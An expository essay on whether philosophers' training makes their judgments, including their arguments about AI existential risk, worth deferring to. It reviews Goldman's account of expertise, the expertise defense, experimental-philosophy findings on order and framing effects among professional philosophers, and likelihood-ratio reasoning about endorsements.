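# Philosophical Expertise and the Weight of Philosophers' Arguments About AI

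## What it would mean for philosophers to be experts

Philosophers wrote a good part of the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of that argument concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend them to have. Other philosophers think the danger is remote or the argument for it is poor. Someone outside the field who learns what one of these philosophers thinks, say from a newspaper interview, has to decide how much, if at all, the fact that a philosopher holds this view should change their own.

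People do defer to respected figures on AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that misaligned AI could kill everyone. Whether it makes sense to defer to philosophers in the same way depends on what they are good at. In the broadest sense, philosophical expertise is any ability, gained by training in philosophy, to do some philosophical task better than otherwise similar people, but this definition doesn't specify which task.

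### Four abilities under one name

People who call a philosopher an expert may mean any of four things. They may mean that the philosopher knows the literature, including who has argued what, which objections followed, and how people answered them. They may mean that the philosopher reasons well, for example by spotting a missing premise or noticing that a word has changed its meaning halfway through an argument. They may also mean that the philosopher has reliable intuitions. An intuition, in this debate, is a judgment about a described case that a person does not consciously infer from a theory. For example, most people judge, without consulting a theory of knowledge, that someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time does not know what time it is. A philosopher with reliable intuitions would get such cases right more often than others do. Finally, they may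 mean that the philosopher is right more often about the questions that the field exists to answer.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert in a subject as someone who holds more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than the vast majority of people, and who can apply that knowledge to new questions. An expert must also meet some minimum standard, though Goldman admits that it is vague. If nearly everyone is full of false beliefs about a subject and Jones has avoided a few of them, Jones is still not an expert.

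Goldman also explains how a person can know a literature thoroughly and still be wrong. He distinguishes a field's primary questions, which its researchers want to answer, from secondary questions about the state of the evidence and what prominent people make of it. Two philosophers could read everything on whether advanced AI would be dangerous and reach opposite conclusions. Both could answer any secondary question correctly, but one of them would be wrong about the primary question. Goldman concedes that people might call both experts in a looser sense, but that sense is of little use to an outsider who wants to know whether AI is dangerous.

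Good reasoning can also lead to a false conclusion if it starts from a false premise. Kilov, in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, points out that experts often fail to transfer their proficiency to other domains, even ones that look similar. Years of work on the concept of knowledge are therefore weak grounds for trusting someone's forecast about AI.

### The missing answer key

Outsiders can sometimes check expertise that they do not share. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. A person who repeatedly gets such things right must have some method that the public lacks. Few philosophical claims can be checked this way. No future event will let the public see whether knowledge is more than justified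 true belief, or whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

The same lack may hamper philosophers while they are learning. *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and colleagues, 2010) pointed to weather forecasting, livestock judging and chess, where trainees see a vast number of cases and quickly find out how each one came out. Experts outperform novices in those fields, but generally not in clinical psychiatry, financial advice or long-term political forecasting, where direct feedback is missing. Steve Clarke, a philosopher who developed the argument in 2013, used the example of a nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack. The nurse finds out whether the hunch was right, which improves the next one. Nobody gets that sort of correction about what morality demands, so Clarke thought it very unlikely that philosophers had developed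 accurate intuitions.

Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, objects that the studies behind this comparison mostly concern prediction, intervention and sorting things into ready-made categories. A philosopher who says what knowledge is makes no prediction. Similarly, psychological egoists, who hold that people ultimately act only out of self-interest, try to explain what is going on when somebody jumps on a grenade; they do not predict that nobody ever will. Bach adds that people become expert at some tasks without much direct feedback, and that these tasks look more like philosophical theorizing. This seems a fair reason to leave the question open, but it offers less support to a philosopher who claims that AI will, or will not, destroy humanity, because that claim is a prediction and Bach does not dispute that good prediction requires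 feedback.

### One task at a time

Whether philosophers are experts in general may be the wrong question. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think of philosophical expertise as a mixed collection of specific skills, which some philosophers have and others lack, and which work only in a narrow range of settings. They came to this view through a dispute over the "expertise defense", the reply that biases found in laypeople's intuitions do not discredit philosophers' intuitions, because philosophers are trained. They complain that both sides treat expertise as a single package of general skills that most philosophers share and can use anywhere.

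Philosophers elicit intuitions by describing cases, invoke them to support claims, assess whether they should be trusted, and synthesize them into something more general. How well philosophers do these things may depend on the subject, because different judgments come from different mental processes and go wrong in different ways. Judgments about what other people know seem to draw on our everyday ability to infer what others are thinking, and people using it tend to treat others as if they had the same information. Judgments about killing one person to save five draw on emotion and can shift with the order in which the cases are presented. A habit that guards against one of these errors may not guard against the other.

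The purpose of a thought experiment matters too. In what Egler and Ross call a standard use, a philosopher takes the judgment about the case as evidence for or against a claim, as with the stopped clock. In an aporetic use, the philosopher aims to produce conflicting judgments. For example, when asked whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every plank during a voyage, people feel inclined to answer both yes and no, which may indicate that one word covers two concepts. In a critical use, the philosopher asks which feature of the description produces the judgment and whether that feature bears on the truth.

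Their worked example is a critical use. A. J. Ayer had argued that when a straight stick looks bent in water, the viewer must be directly aware of something other than the stick, a "sense-datum" that has the properties the stick only appears to have. J. L. Austin replied that the argument relies on the ordinary associations of words like "looks" and "appears". In ordinary talk, "the church seems gothic to her" suggests that she would judge it to be gothic, while Ayer needed a sense that implies no such judgement, only that the stick looks a certain way from where the viewer stands. Half a century later, Fischer and colleagues tested Austin's suspicion by analysing a large body of text and asking people how plausible various sentences were. They found that the link between "looks" and "judges" is so strong that readers make the inference even when the context counts against it, much as many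 people who hear of a surgeon picture a man. The inference then conflicts with the stated fact that the stick is straight, and this conflict makes Ayer's conclusion feel natural.

Egler and Ross count this as one case in which a philosophical skill protects against one bias, and recommend agnosticism about the rest. Even this case needs some caution, because Ayer was a trained philosopher, and so were Bertrand Russell and C. D. Broad, who had put forward very similar versions of the argument. The protection came from Austin's particular method, and we cannot tell from a success picked out afterwards how often that method fails.

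Arguments about AI risk divide into similar tasks, which include defining "intelligence" and "goal", checking whether the conclusion follows, judging imagined cases, and estimating how machines will behave and how soon. Nado (2015), in *Philosophical expertise and scientific expertise*, argues that the analogy with science supports a default assumption that philosophers have some kind of expertise, though not expertise in intuition. That assumption might extend to defining terms and checking inferences. A philosopher who has not studied machines has no obvious claim to expertise in how they will behave.

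### Following the argument or trusting its author

When a philosopher publishes an argument, readers can evaluate the argument or rely on the fact that the philosopher believes it. Evaluating the argument means checking its premises and how well they support the conclusion. Deferring means believing something because a person judged to be an expert believes it, not because of the reasons given. Goldman describes an intermediate case, in which a reader who cannot check the premises notices that one debater rebuts every point while the other leaves points unanswered, and may infer that the better debater knows more. He calls this a delicate matter because a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are.

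Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains why the two kinds of evidence do not simply add up. A famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising claim about rocks. On their bare word, the geologist deserves far more belief. If both then present equally good technical cases and the references check out, the geologist keeps a minor advantage at best. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts, so an expert's belief is a sign of arguments that the listener has not yet seen. For a listener who has seen and understood them all, the sign is redundant:

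P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

His analogy is a sidewalk with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When the sprinkler is on, there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%, but someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night.

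In practice readers rarely get that far. Yudkowsky grants that good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and that judging a single step may take decades of experience. For example, according to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, people who expected a "fast take-off" (a sudden jump to overwhelming machine ability) in the early or mid-2000s had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower one. Others published such arguments later, and a number of people moved towards them. A careful reader in 2005 could have followed every step of the case for a fast take-off without knowing many of the arguments against it.

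Many philosophers think that deference is out of place in their subject. Ranalli (2020), in *The puzzle of philosophical testimony*, imagines someone who believes that knowledge is more than justified true belief purely because an epistemologist said so. Something seems wrong with this, but it is hard to see why philosophy should differ so much from other fields. Allen (2019), in *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony?*, answers no, and suggests this may be because philosophy does not aim at truth. Gaultier (2025), in *The Puzzle of Philosophical Testimony and the Place of Understanding in Philosophy*, instead appeals to the central place of understanding in the subject. Neither explanation gives outsiders much reason not to defer on whether AI will destroy humanity. That is a question of fact, and a voter or an official may need the best available answer without having time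 to acquire the understanding.

### How far an endorsement should move a belief

The philosopher John Hardwig held that an expert's word gives a layperson reasons to believe a claim but is not evidence for it. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, uses probability theory to show that it can be evidence. Suppose the expert's assertion makes it more likely that the expert has strong evidence, and strong evidence makes the claim more likely. If the assertion does not lower the claim's probability in some other way, whether or not the expert has that evidence, then it raises the probability of the claim. Moretti restricts the result to natural science and mathematics, partly because an economist who publicly predicts a market fall can help to cause it. A warning about AI might instead make the predicted harm less likely, by prompting precautions. In philosophy, the doubtful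 step is probably the earlier one, from a philosopher's confidence to their having strong evidence.

The size of the change depends on a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Goldman applies the same measure to experts' beliefs. For a philosopher's endorsement the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(endorses | true) / P(endorses | false)

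Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose, for illustration, that a philosopher would endorse the claim with a probability of 80% if it were true and 40% if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so an endorsement doubles the odds to 2 to 9 and raises the belief from 10% to about 18%. If the philosopher considered the claim and did not endorse it, the ratio is 20% to 60%, or one third, which should lower the belief from 10% to under 4%.

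If the philosopher would endorse the claim with 80% probability whether it is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the reader's belief stays at 10%. The philosopher's confidence, fame and long study matter here only if they make endorsement more likely for true claims than for false ones. If the probability of endorsement were 80% for a true claim and 8% for a false one, a single endorsement would raise the reader's belief from 10% to about 53%. The rule is also consistent with Yudkowsky's point. A reader who has already taken the argument into account must ask how likely the endorsement was given that argument, and if they have fully understood it, the ratio will be close to 1.

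The difficulty is finding the two rates. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions* (2024) deals with a similar problem in forensic science. It describes how people who receive an expert's opinion can work out their own likelihood ratio for it instead of deferring, and how heavily the result depends on validation data, such as records of how examiners did on samples whose source was known. Philosophers have no comparable stock of solved cases, so an estimate of their ratio has to come from less direct evidence. The places to look are these:

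- Philosophers' intuitions, if training makes them more accurate than other people's.
- Moral knowledge. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, distinguishes strong moral experts, who reliably reach true moral conclusions, from weak ones, who reliably show what follows from moral positions that may be true.
- Skill in reasoning, if studying philosophy improves it.
- Agreement across the field, or among the specialists who work on AI risk.
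- The record of what philosophers have already claimed about AI.
- Thought experiments and clear concepts, which might help readers to evaluate an argument for themselves even where the philosopher's own verdict deserves no special trust.

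## The argument that training protects philosophers' intuitions

Philosophers often test a theory by imagining a case and asking what would be true in it. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe this "method of cases" as checking an account of a concept against people's judgments about carefully constructed scenarios. In the best-known example, Edmund Gettier used it in 1963 against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

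Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith has no idea where Brown is, but an "either-or" statement is true as long as one half of it is. Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. So Smith believes something true, for good reasons, and the theory implies that Smith knows it. Most people who read the case judge that Smith does not. If they are right, the theory is false.

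In this method, a philosopher describes a case, readers judge it, and the philosopher keeps or rejects a theory depending on whether it implies the same judgment. The dispute about expertise is over whether trained philosophers judge cases better than other people do.

### The challenge from experimental philosophy

Experimental philosophers give written cases to people, usually without philosophical training, and study what changes their answers. *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (Weinberg, Nichols and Stich, 2001) argued that much work on the theory of knowledge would be in serious trouble if intuitions about knowledge differed between groups, and presented evidence that they do. In one case, Bob thinks that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is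 also American. Most Western respondents said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car. More than 60% of respondents whose families came from the Indian subcontinent disagreed.

A reader's family background doesn't affect whether Bob knows something. If two groups disagree about the same question, at least one of them is wrong, so philosophers who rely on their own group's answer need some reason to think that it is right.

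This result has not held up. Kim and Yuan (2015), in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in the Gettier Car Case Intuition*, repeated the experiment and found no difference between cultures. Horvath (2023), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, cites a larger 2017 project led by Edouard Machery, in which a clear majority of laypeople across cultures and languages judged Gettier cases as philosophers do. Joshua Knobe, a leading experimental philosopher, reviewed studies of many kinds of case and concluded in 2021 that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups and situations.

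Effects of presentation have been harder to dismiss. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) asked people whether Mr. Truetemp knows that it is 71 degrees. His brain, unknown to him, is wired to produce correct beliefs about the temperature. People who had just read about a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say yes than those who read about Truetemp first, and people who had just read about a clear case of ignorance were more willing. This is an order effect, a change in judgment caused by the order in which cases are shown. Horvath thinks that most findings in the field replicate fairly well, and that doubts about individual studies therefore don't answer the challenge.

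Knobe's conclusion makes the method of cases seem more reliable, but it gives little reason to defer to philosophers. If laypeople already judge Gettier cases as philosophers do, a philosopher's verdict on such a case deserves no more trust than a layperson's. Agreement across cultures also does not show that the shared judgments are accurate, because people everywhere could be making the same mistake.

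### The expertise defense

Around 2010, almost all the available experiments had tested laypeople, and several philosophers argued that the results therefore said little about philosophy as professionals practice it. The main versions came from Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, and from Timothy Williamson, in a book of 2007 and an article of 2011. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

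1. The experiments that found judgments varying with irrelevant factors mostly tested people without philosophical training.
2. Judging hypothetical cases is a task characteristic of philosophy, and philosophers train for it, much as mathematicians and lawyers train for their own tasks.
3. When people train for a task, the failures of untrained people give no good reason to expect the same failures from trained ones, unless specific evidence shows that the training makes no substantial difference.
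4. Nobody has produced such evidence about philosophical training.
5. So the experiments give no good reason to distrust philosophers' judgments about cases.

Ludwig defends the second premise by imagining a survey that asks people in a New York park which has more members, the series 0, 1, 2, 3, ... or the series 1, 3, 5, 7, .... He guesses that most would choose the first, since it seems to contain everything in the second and more. Art students might well say the same, while most MIT students would correctly answer that neither has more. Each number *n* in the first series pairs with exactly one number in the second, 2*n* + 1, and no number in either series lacks a partner. Nobody would conclude from such a survey that mathematicians should stop trusting their methods. In Ludwig's view, the MIT students share everyone else's concept of number but have become more sensitive to its structure.

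The example shows that training can improve answers, but it is a poor example of trained intuition. Mathematicians know that the series are equally large because they can produce the pairing, and anyone who doubts them can check it. Ludwig recommends considered judgments, which bring out the basis for an answer, over quick ones. Intuitions come without reasoning that others can check, so the example supports trusting philosophers who can show their reasoning, but leaves open how far to trust those who can only report how a case strikes them.

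Another of Ludwig's examples comes closer to supporting his argument. In a survey about proper names, students in Hong Kong and at Rutgers University in New Jersey read a story in which the mathematician Gödel had stolen his theorem from a man called Schmidt. John, a character who knows of Gödel only as the discoverer of the theorem, uses the name "Gödel", and the students had to say whom he is talking about. The two groups tended to give different answers. Ludwig points out that the question doesn't distinguish whom John means to talk about from whom the name refers to in English. A philosopher of language would notice the ambiguity at once, and would probably guess which question the experimenters meant.

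*The Expertise Defense and Experimental Philosophy of Free Will* generalizes this thought, arguing that training helps philosophers form intuitions because it helps them understand the case. Its example is determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. When students read a story in which a supercomputer deduces, 20 years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on a certain day, 83% said he was to blame for the robbery. But more recent experiments indicate that most novices misunderstand determinism, in which case their answers may not be about determinism. The article concedes that philosophers who understand the case may still be just as open to order effects as novices. Training should also help less when a case is easy to understand. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has made this point about runaway trolleys, since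 a novice can easily understand that pulling a lever will kill one person and save five.

### Who has to prove what

Williamson argued mainly for premises 3 and 4. He said that philosophy students learn to apply general concepts to examples with care similar to that which law students learn to bring to hypothetical cases. He also said that physicists do not suspend their research to study their own competence because undergraduates do badly in the laboratory. In a passage that Mizrahi's *Three Arguments against the Expertise Defense* quotes at length, Williamson adds that the critics themselves accept that philosophical training improves informal argument and the close reading of texts. He sees no reason why training should fail for thought experiments alone, and he thinks that anyone who says it does should provide evidence.

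The critics replied that those who claim expertise should demonstrate it. Nado observes in *Philosophical expertise* that much of the debate has been about which side has this burden of proof. That question may have no answer. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong considered rules that would assign the burden by a claim's form, by how strongly people believe it, or by the consequences of error, and found that none of them helps.

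The burden of proof matters less to an outsider than to the two sides, because it determines which side must argue next. An outsider deciding how far to trust a philosopher's verdict needs an estimate of how much more often philosophers endorse true verdicts than false ones, and the lack of proof that training fails doesn't provide one. Premise 4 is also harder to defend now that experimenters have tested philosophers directly, and Mizrahi bases much of his case on the results.

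### Can intuition improve without feedback?

Gonnerman and colleagues objected to the second premise on the grounds that philosophers don't get clear, frequent feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience produces expertise only when it comes with such feedback. Physics students can't always check an answer directly, but they can learn a body of established theory. Philosophers have little established theory in the areas where they appeal to intuitions, because the intuitions are supposed to help them choose between theories.

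Williamson thought that this undersold philosophical training. He judged that philosophy meets "about two and a half" of three conditions that favor genuine expertise: repeated practice with fast and accurate feedback, breaking a task into parts, and using external aids. The shortfall matters a good deal, though, if it is in feedback. Philosophy students get quick reactions to their judgments from teachers and each other, but these reactions are only as accurate as the people who give them. A whole department could therefore learn to agree without any of its members becoming more reliable.

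The more promising way to resist the argument is to deny that feedback is always necessary. Steve Clarke's version relies on the claim that *every* field known to have produced accurate professional intuitions offers clear, reliable and timely feedback, so even a few exceptions would weaken it. *Expertise*, a post on the philosophy site The Brains Blog, proposes political forecasters as an exception, since some of them do better than chance although nobody can rehearse a political event or break it into parts for practice. This exception is weak, because forecasters do eventually learn whether the event happened by the date they gave. Bach offers better exceptions. In a 1972 study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients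 lived. The features they had recorded did predict survival once a statistical model combined them, so the doctors knew what to look for even though they could not turn it into a good prediction.

Bach finds this encouraging for philosophers, whose work also involves deciding which considerations are relevant. That seems right, but a verdict on a thought experiment seems more like the doctors' overall rating than their list of features. Someone who says "Smith does not know" has already combined the features of the case into a single answer, and the study gives no reason to think that experts without feedback do that part well. The study fits better with the view that philosophers are good at something other than having intuitions.

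### Two ways to do without expert intuition

Nado holds a view of this kind, as do Egler and Ross. Nado thinks philosophers' skill lies in what they do after they judge a case, when they assess and criticize the judgment and, if necessary, reject it or explain it away. She doesn't think this answers the experimental challenge, because people who are good at analyzing a judgment may still fail to notice that the order of the cases produced it. Egler and Ross are more hopeful, but only about particular methods applied to particular problems, such as Austin's analysis of "looks".

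The book *Forming Impressions* (2020) takes an intermediate position, suggesting that philosophers improve their intuitions as they work by drawing distinctions, clarifying meanings and finding analogies. Readers of Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, for example, reach the story about Gödel and Schmidt only in the second lecture, after the first has prepared them to see what is at stake, whereas people who read the story in a survey have had no such preparation. A commenter on the author's blog posts summarizing the book objected that philosophy may well change what people find intuitive without bringing it any closer to the truth. The author replied that we can know in general that drawing distinctions helps, and that this knowledge may itself rely on intuitions, which will not satisfy anyone who already doubts them.

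A more radical response denies that philosophers rest their case on intuitions. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Cappelen holds that relying on intuitions as evidence is not characteristic of philosophers, and that experimental philosophy therefore starts from a false assumption. Max Deutsch argues for much the same view. Both reread famous texts to see how philosophers supported their claims about each case. On this reading, Gettier gave a reason why Smith lacks knowledge, which is that his belief is true "by the sheerest coincidence", rather than asking readers to consult a feeling. Readers can examine that reason like any other.

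Horvath accepts this account and rejects the expertise defense, calling "intuitive expertise" largely a myth. He admits that there are exceptions such as the moral philosopher Frances Kamm, who openly relies on intuitions, and that nobody knows how common each practice is. Critics object that reasons need premises, such as the premise that a belief that is true by coincidence can't be knowledge, and that these premises may themselves rest on intuition. Horvath answers that such premises are often general principles, and experimenters have hardly studied intuitions about those. This protects philosophers from the existing experiments, but it gives no reason to think that their intuitions about principles are any better than their intuitions about cases.

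### What each position predicts

The expertise defense has a stronger and a weaker version, which Horvath calls the master model and the immunity model. On the master model, philosophers compare to laypeople roughly as chess masters compare to club players. A player with an international master's rating of 2400 loses to an average club player, rated 1800, about 0.6% of the time. If philosophers were masters in this sense, an occasional order effect would hardly matter, just as it hardly matters that chess masters are subject to some order effects. On the immunity model, philosophers need only resist distortion better than other people do.

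| Position | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Philosophers are masters at judging cases | Very large differences between philosophers' and laypeople's verdicts, at least within the philosophers' own specialty |
| Training gives immunity to bias | Substantially smaller order and framing effects among philosophers, across a wide range of cases, even if their verdicts are otherwise similar |
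| Philosophers are skilled at using intuitions | Possibly the same biases in first verdicts, but more success at working out which verdicts to discard |
| Philosophers improve their intuitions through discussion | Smaller biases after the relevant distinctions and background than before them |
| Philosophers argue for their verdicts | Reasons, and not bare appeals to intuition, in most published discussions of cases; verdicts that change when the reasons do |

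A survey that asks philosophers and laypeople for quick verdicts can test only the first two of these. Another kind of study provides a little evidence about the last. In 2017 Tomasz Wysocki gave people a stopped-clock case. Some versions included an argument that the person in the case knows the time, and others included an argument that the person doesn't. Neither argument significantly affected people's judgments. If arguments leave philosophers equally unmoved, the reasons in their papers may be rationalizations of verdicts they reached intuitively, and the experimental challenge returns. One experiment with one case can't establish that, and a reason can be good even if it persuades nobody.

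## Experiments comparing philosophers' judgments with other people's

Researchers can test the expertise defense directly by giving philosophers and other people the same cases and varying something that should make no difference, such as the order of the cases. If training protects philosophers, their answers should vary less. *Philosophers' linguistic expertise* (Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot 2022) counted eight studies that clearly took this approach. All eight concerned ethics or related questions such as free will, and in each the philosophers' judgments varied with something irrelevant.

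Philosophy has no agreed set of correct answers, so these studies mostly measure whether judgments are stable. If someone's verdicts change with the order of the cases, they can't all be right. But a person could also be stable and always wrong, so we would learn less from a good result than from a bad one.

### Trolleys in two orders

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers' moral judgments about a set of stories with those of academics in other fields and people without a graduate degree. Schwitzgebel (2012) reported 320 philosophers' answers to one of the stories, so at least that many took part. One pair of stories was a version of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only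 by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Respondents rated each act on a seven-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad".

Opinions of Push are fairly steady, while opinions of Switch depend on what people have just read. Those who read Push first usually condemn it, and then tend to condemn Switch as well. Those who read Switch first often approve of it, but condemn Push anyway. Schwitzgebel (2011) reported how many people in each group gave the two acts the same rating:

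| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| No graduate degree | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The shift looks largest in the last group, which had 91 members, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. Two other kinds of story gave similar results. In one, a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl. In the other, someone either snatches away a drowning person's life vest or fails to offer one.

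At the end of the survey, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of the double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. Many philosophers use it to explain why Push is worse than Switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the order of the drunk-driver stories worked in the same direction, the gap was wider, at 70% compared with 28%. The order made no difference to non-philosophers' views of the doctrine, perhaps because many of them didn't see the connection.

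Schwitzgebel suggested that in such cases philosophers are better at finding principles to rationalize their judgments than at applying principles consistently. This would be worse than ordinary instability, because a philosopher asked for reasons would offer a principle that seemed to support the verdict independently, when the order of the stories had produced both.

### A larger test, with time to think

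Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried again in 2015 under conditions more favorable to expertise. They emailed people in US university departments that they had not contacted before, and analyzed answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. A random half of the respondents were told to think of arguments on both sides and to consider how they would respond if the wording were different, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the others.

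Everyone read Switch and one other trolley case, either Push or a variant called Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever to drop someone through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. They then read two stories modeled on an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200. Program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other respondents read about the same programs in terms of deaths, so that under Program A 600 people will die. If the wording changes people's choices even though the facts are the same, that is a framing effect.

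In the first such story they read, 79% of philosophers chose the risky program under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The wording shifted philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points and the other academics' by 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Being told to reflect did not reduce the effect of the wording.

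The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be rational. People might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved, and "600 people will die" to mean that at least 600 will die. On this reading, Program A is better than the gamble under the first wording and worse under the second, so a sensible person would switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same pattern should then have appeared in the second story, where answers moved closer to an even split. They add that experts on framing presumably know the numbers are exact, yet philosophers who claimed this expertise were swayed just as much.

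The second reply is stronger, because people answering a second story may want to match their first answer. Another possible excuse is that both programs save 200 people on average, so a respondent with no preference could choose based on the wording without making a mistake. Neither excuse helps the expertise defense much, because both apply equally to laypeople and so give philosophers no advantage.

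The trolley results are less clear-cut. Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found no significant difference between philosophers and others, but their percentages imply a smaller shift among philosophers when the order of the cases changed. About 35% of all respondents rated the two trolley cases alike when Switch came first and 57% when it came second, compared with about 39% and 53% of philosophers. A trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in twelve.

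Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study was very likely to detect near-immunity to order effects among philosophers, but it could easily have missed a modest advantage. It had 95% statistical power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, for an odds ratio of 1.23 on the difference between the groups' order effects. Because they coded each yes-or-no variable as +1 or −1, the gap between the two groups' order effects spans four of the units in which this figure is expressed. One group's odds ratio would therefore have to be 1.23⁴, or about 2.3, times the other's for the study to have that chance of detecting the difference.

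The order of the trolley cases made more difference to the philosophy professors who specialized in ethics than to other philosophers. Among the specialists, 26% rated the cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, while among all other philosophers the figure rose from 42% to 52%. With only 99 specialists and many comparisons of this kind, the difference between the two groups may be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that specialists are better protected from order effects. Reflection made people less likely to rate the cases alike (39%, against 54% without it), but it didn't reduce the effect of order.

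The most damaging finding of 2012, that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, did not reappear. In the new survey, 59% endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, and 62% after reading it second. However, the new survey differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research took the version closest to the original, which is too few for a fair comparison. Reading Drop instead of Push did affect philosophers' views on another principle. Among those who had read Drop, 32% said that harming one person to help several is morally better when the harm is personal and face-to-face, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. There is therefore stronger evidence that irrelevant factors distort philosophers' verdicts on cases than that they distort philosophers' principles.

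### Do philosophers already know their answers?

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objects that the 2012 study gave the two groups different tasks. A layperson who reads Switch has to form a judgment, but a philosopher has probably read about the case, taught it, and perhaps published on it, and would naturally report the opinion they already hold. The order of the stories should then make no difference, even if philosophers' intuitions are no better than anyone else's, because any distortion would have happened years earlier. Since the order did matter, Rini thinks something odd was going on, which we should understand before drawing conclusions about expertise.

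Rini estimates that the order of the cases affected 42% of philosophers' answers about the doctrine of the double effect, so a large minority of answers needs explaining. Some respondents may have exaggerated their qualifications online. Others may have given a fleeting reaction instead of what John Rawls, in 1951, called a considered judgment, which is confident, stable and attentive to the facts of the case. She also raises the possibility, which Nado defends, that philosophers have no better intuitions than other people but make better use of them.

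Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study partly addresses Rini's objection. They recruited through department websites, which makes false credentials less likely, and asked respondents whether they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect before the experiment. Forty percent of the philosophers said yes, and the order of the cases influenced them no less than it influenced the other philosophers. Rini accepts that philosophers would have a problem if they could not tell when they had reached a considered judgment, and this result suggests that some of them can't. It isn't conclusive, because this comparison had less statistical power than the one between philosophers and other academics. Rini's objection also suggests a better experiment, which would use cases new to both groups so that neither could rely on an earlier answer.

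### A bias that disappeared

Actor-observer bias is a tendency to judge one's own acts differently from the same acts by someone else. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested for it using a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a visitor to a South American town can save a group of captives from execution by shooting one of them. Some respondents read that the visitor was "you", and others that he was a man called Jim. Among 40 undergraduates, 19% thought that "you" had a moral obligation to shoot, and 53% thought that Jim did. Among 62 philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. In the Switch case, given to 49 philosophers, 89% said that "you" may divert the trolley and 64% said that "John" may. Undergraduates in an earlier experiment had been more likely to say that someone else may divert it than that they themselves may.

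Tobia and colleagues considered whether philosophers might have a good reason for the difference, such as believing that their own motives are purer than Jim's. They replied that anyone making this defense would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that it is true.

A simpler explanation is that the bias doesn't exist. Only about 30 philosophers read each version of the Williams story, so the result depends on the answers of about eight people. In a pilot study that Schwitzgebel described, about 200 philosophers read each version of a similar hostage story. They rated the killing 3.9 on average when "you" did it and 4.2 when a woman called Nancy did, which was not a significant difference. The other groups showed no difference either. *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 2008) reported the original finding about undergraduates and the trolley,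 but a project that repeated many experiments in the field failed to reproduce it in 2018.

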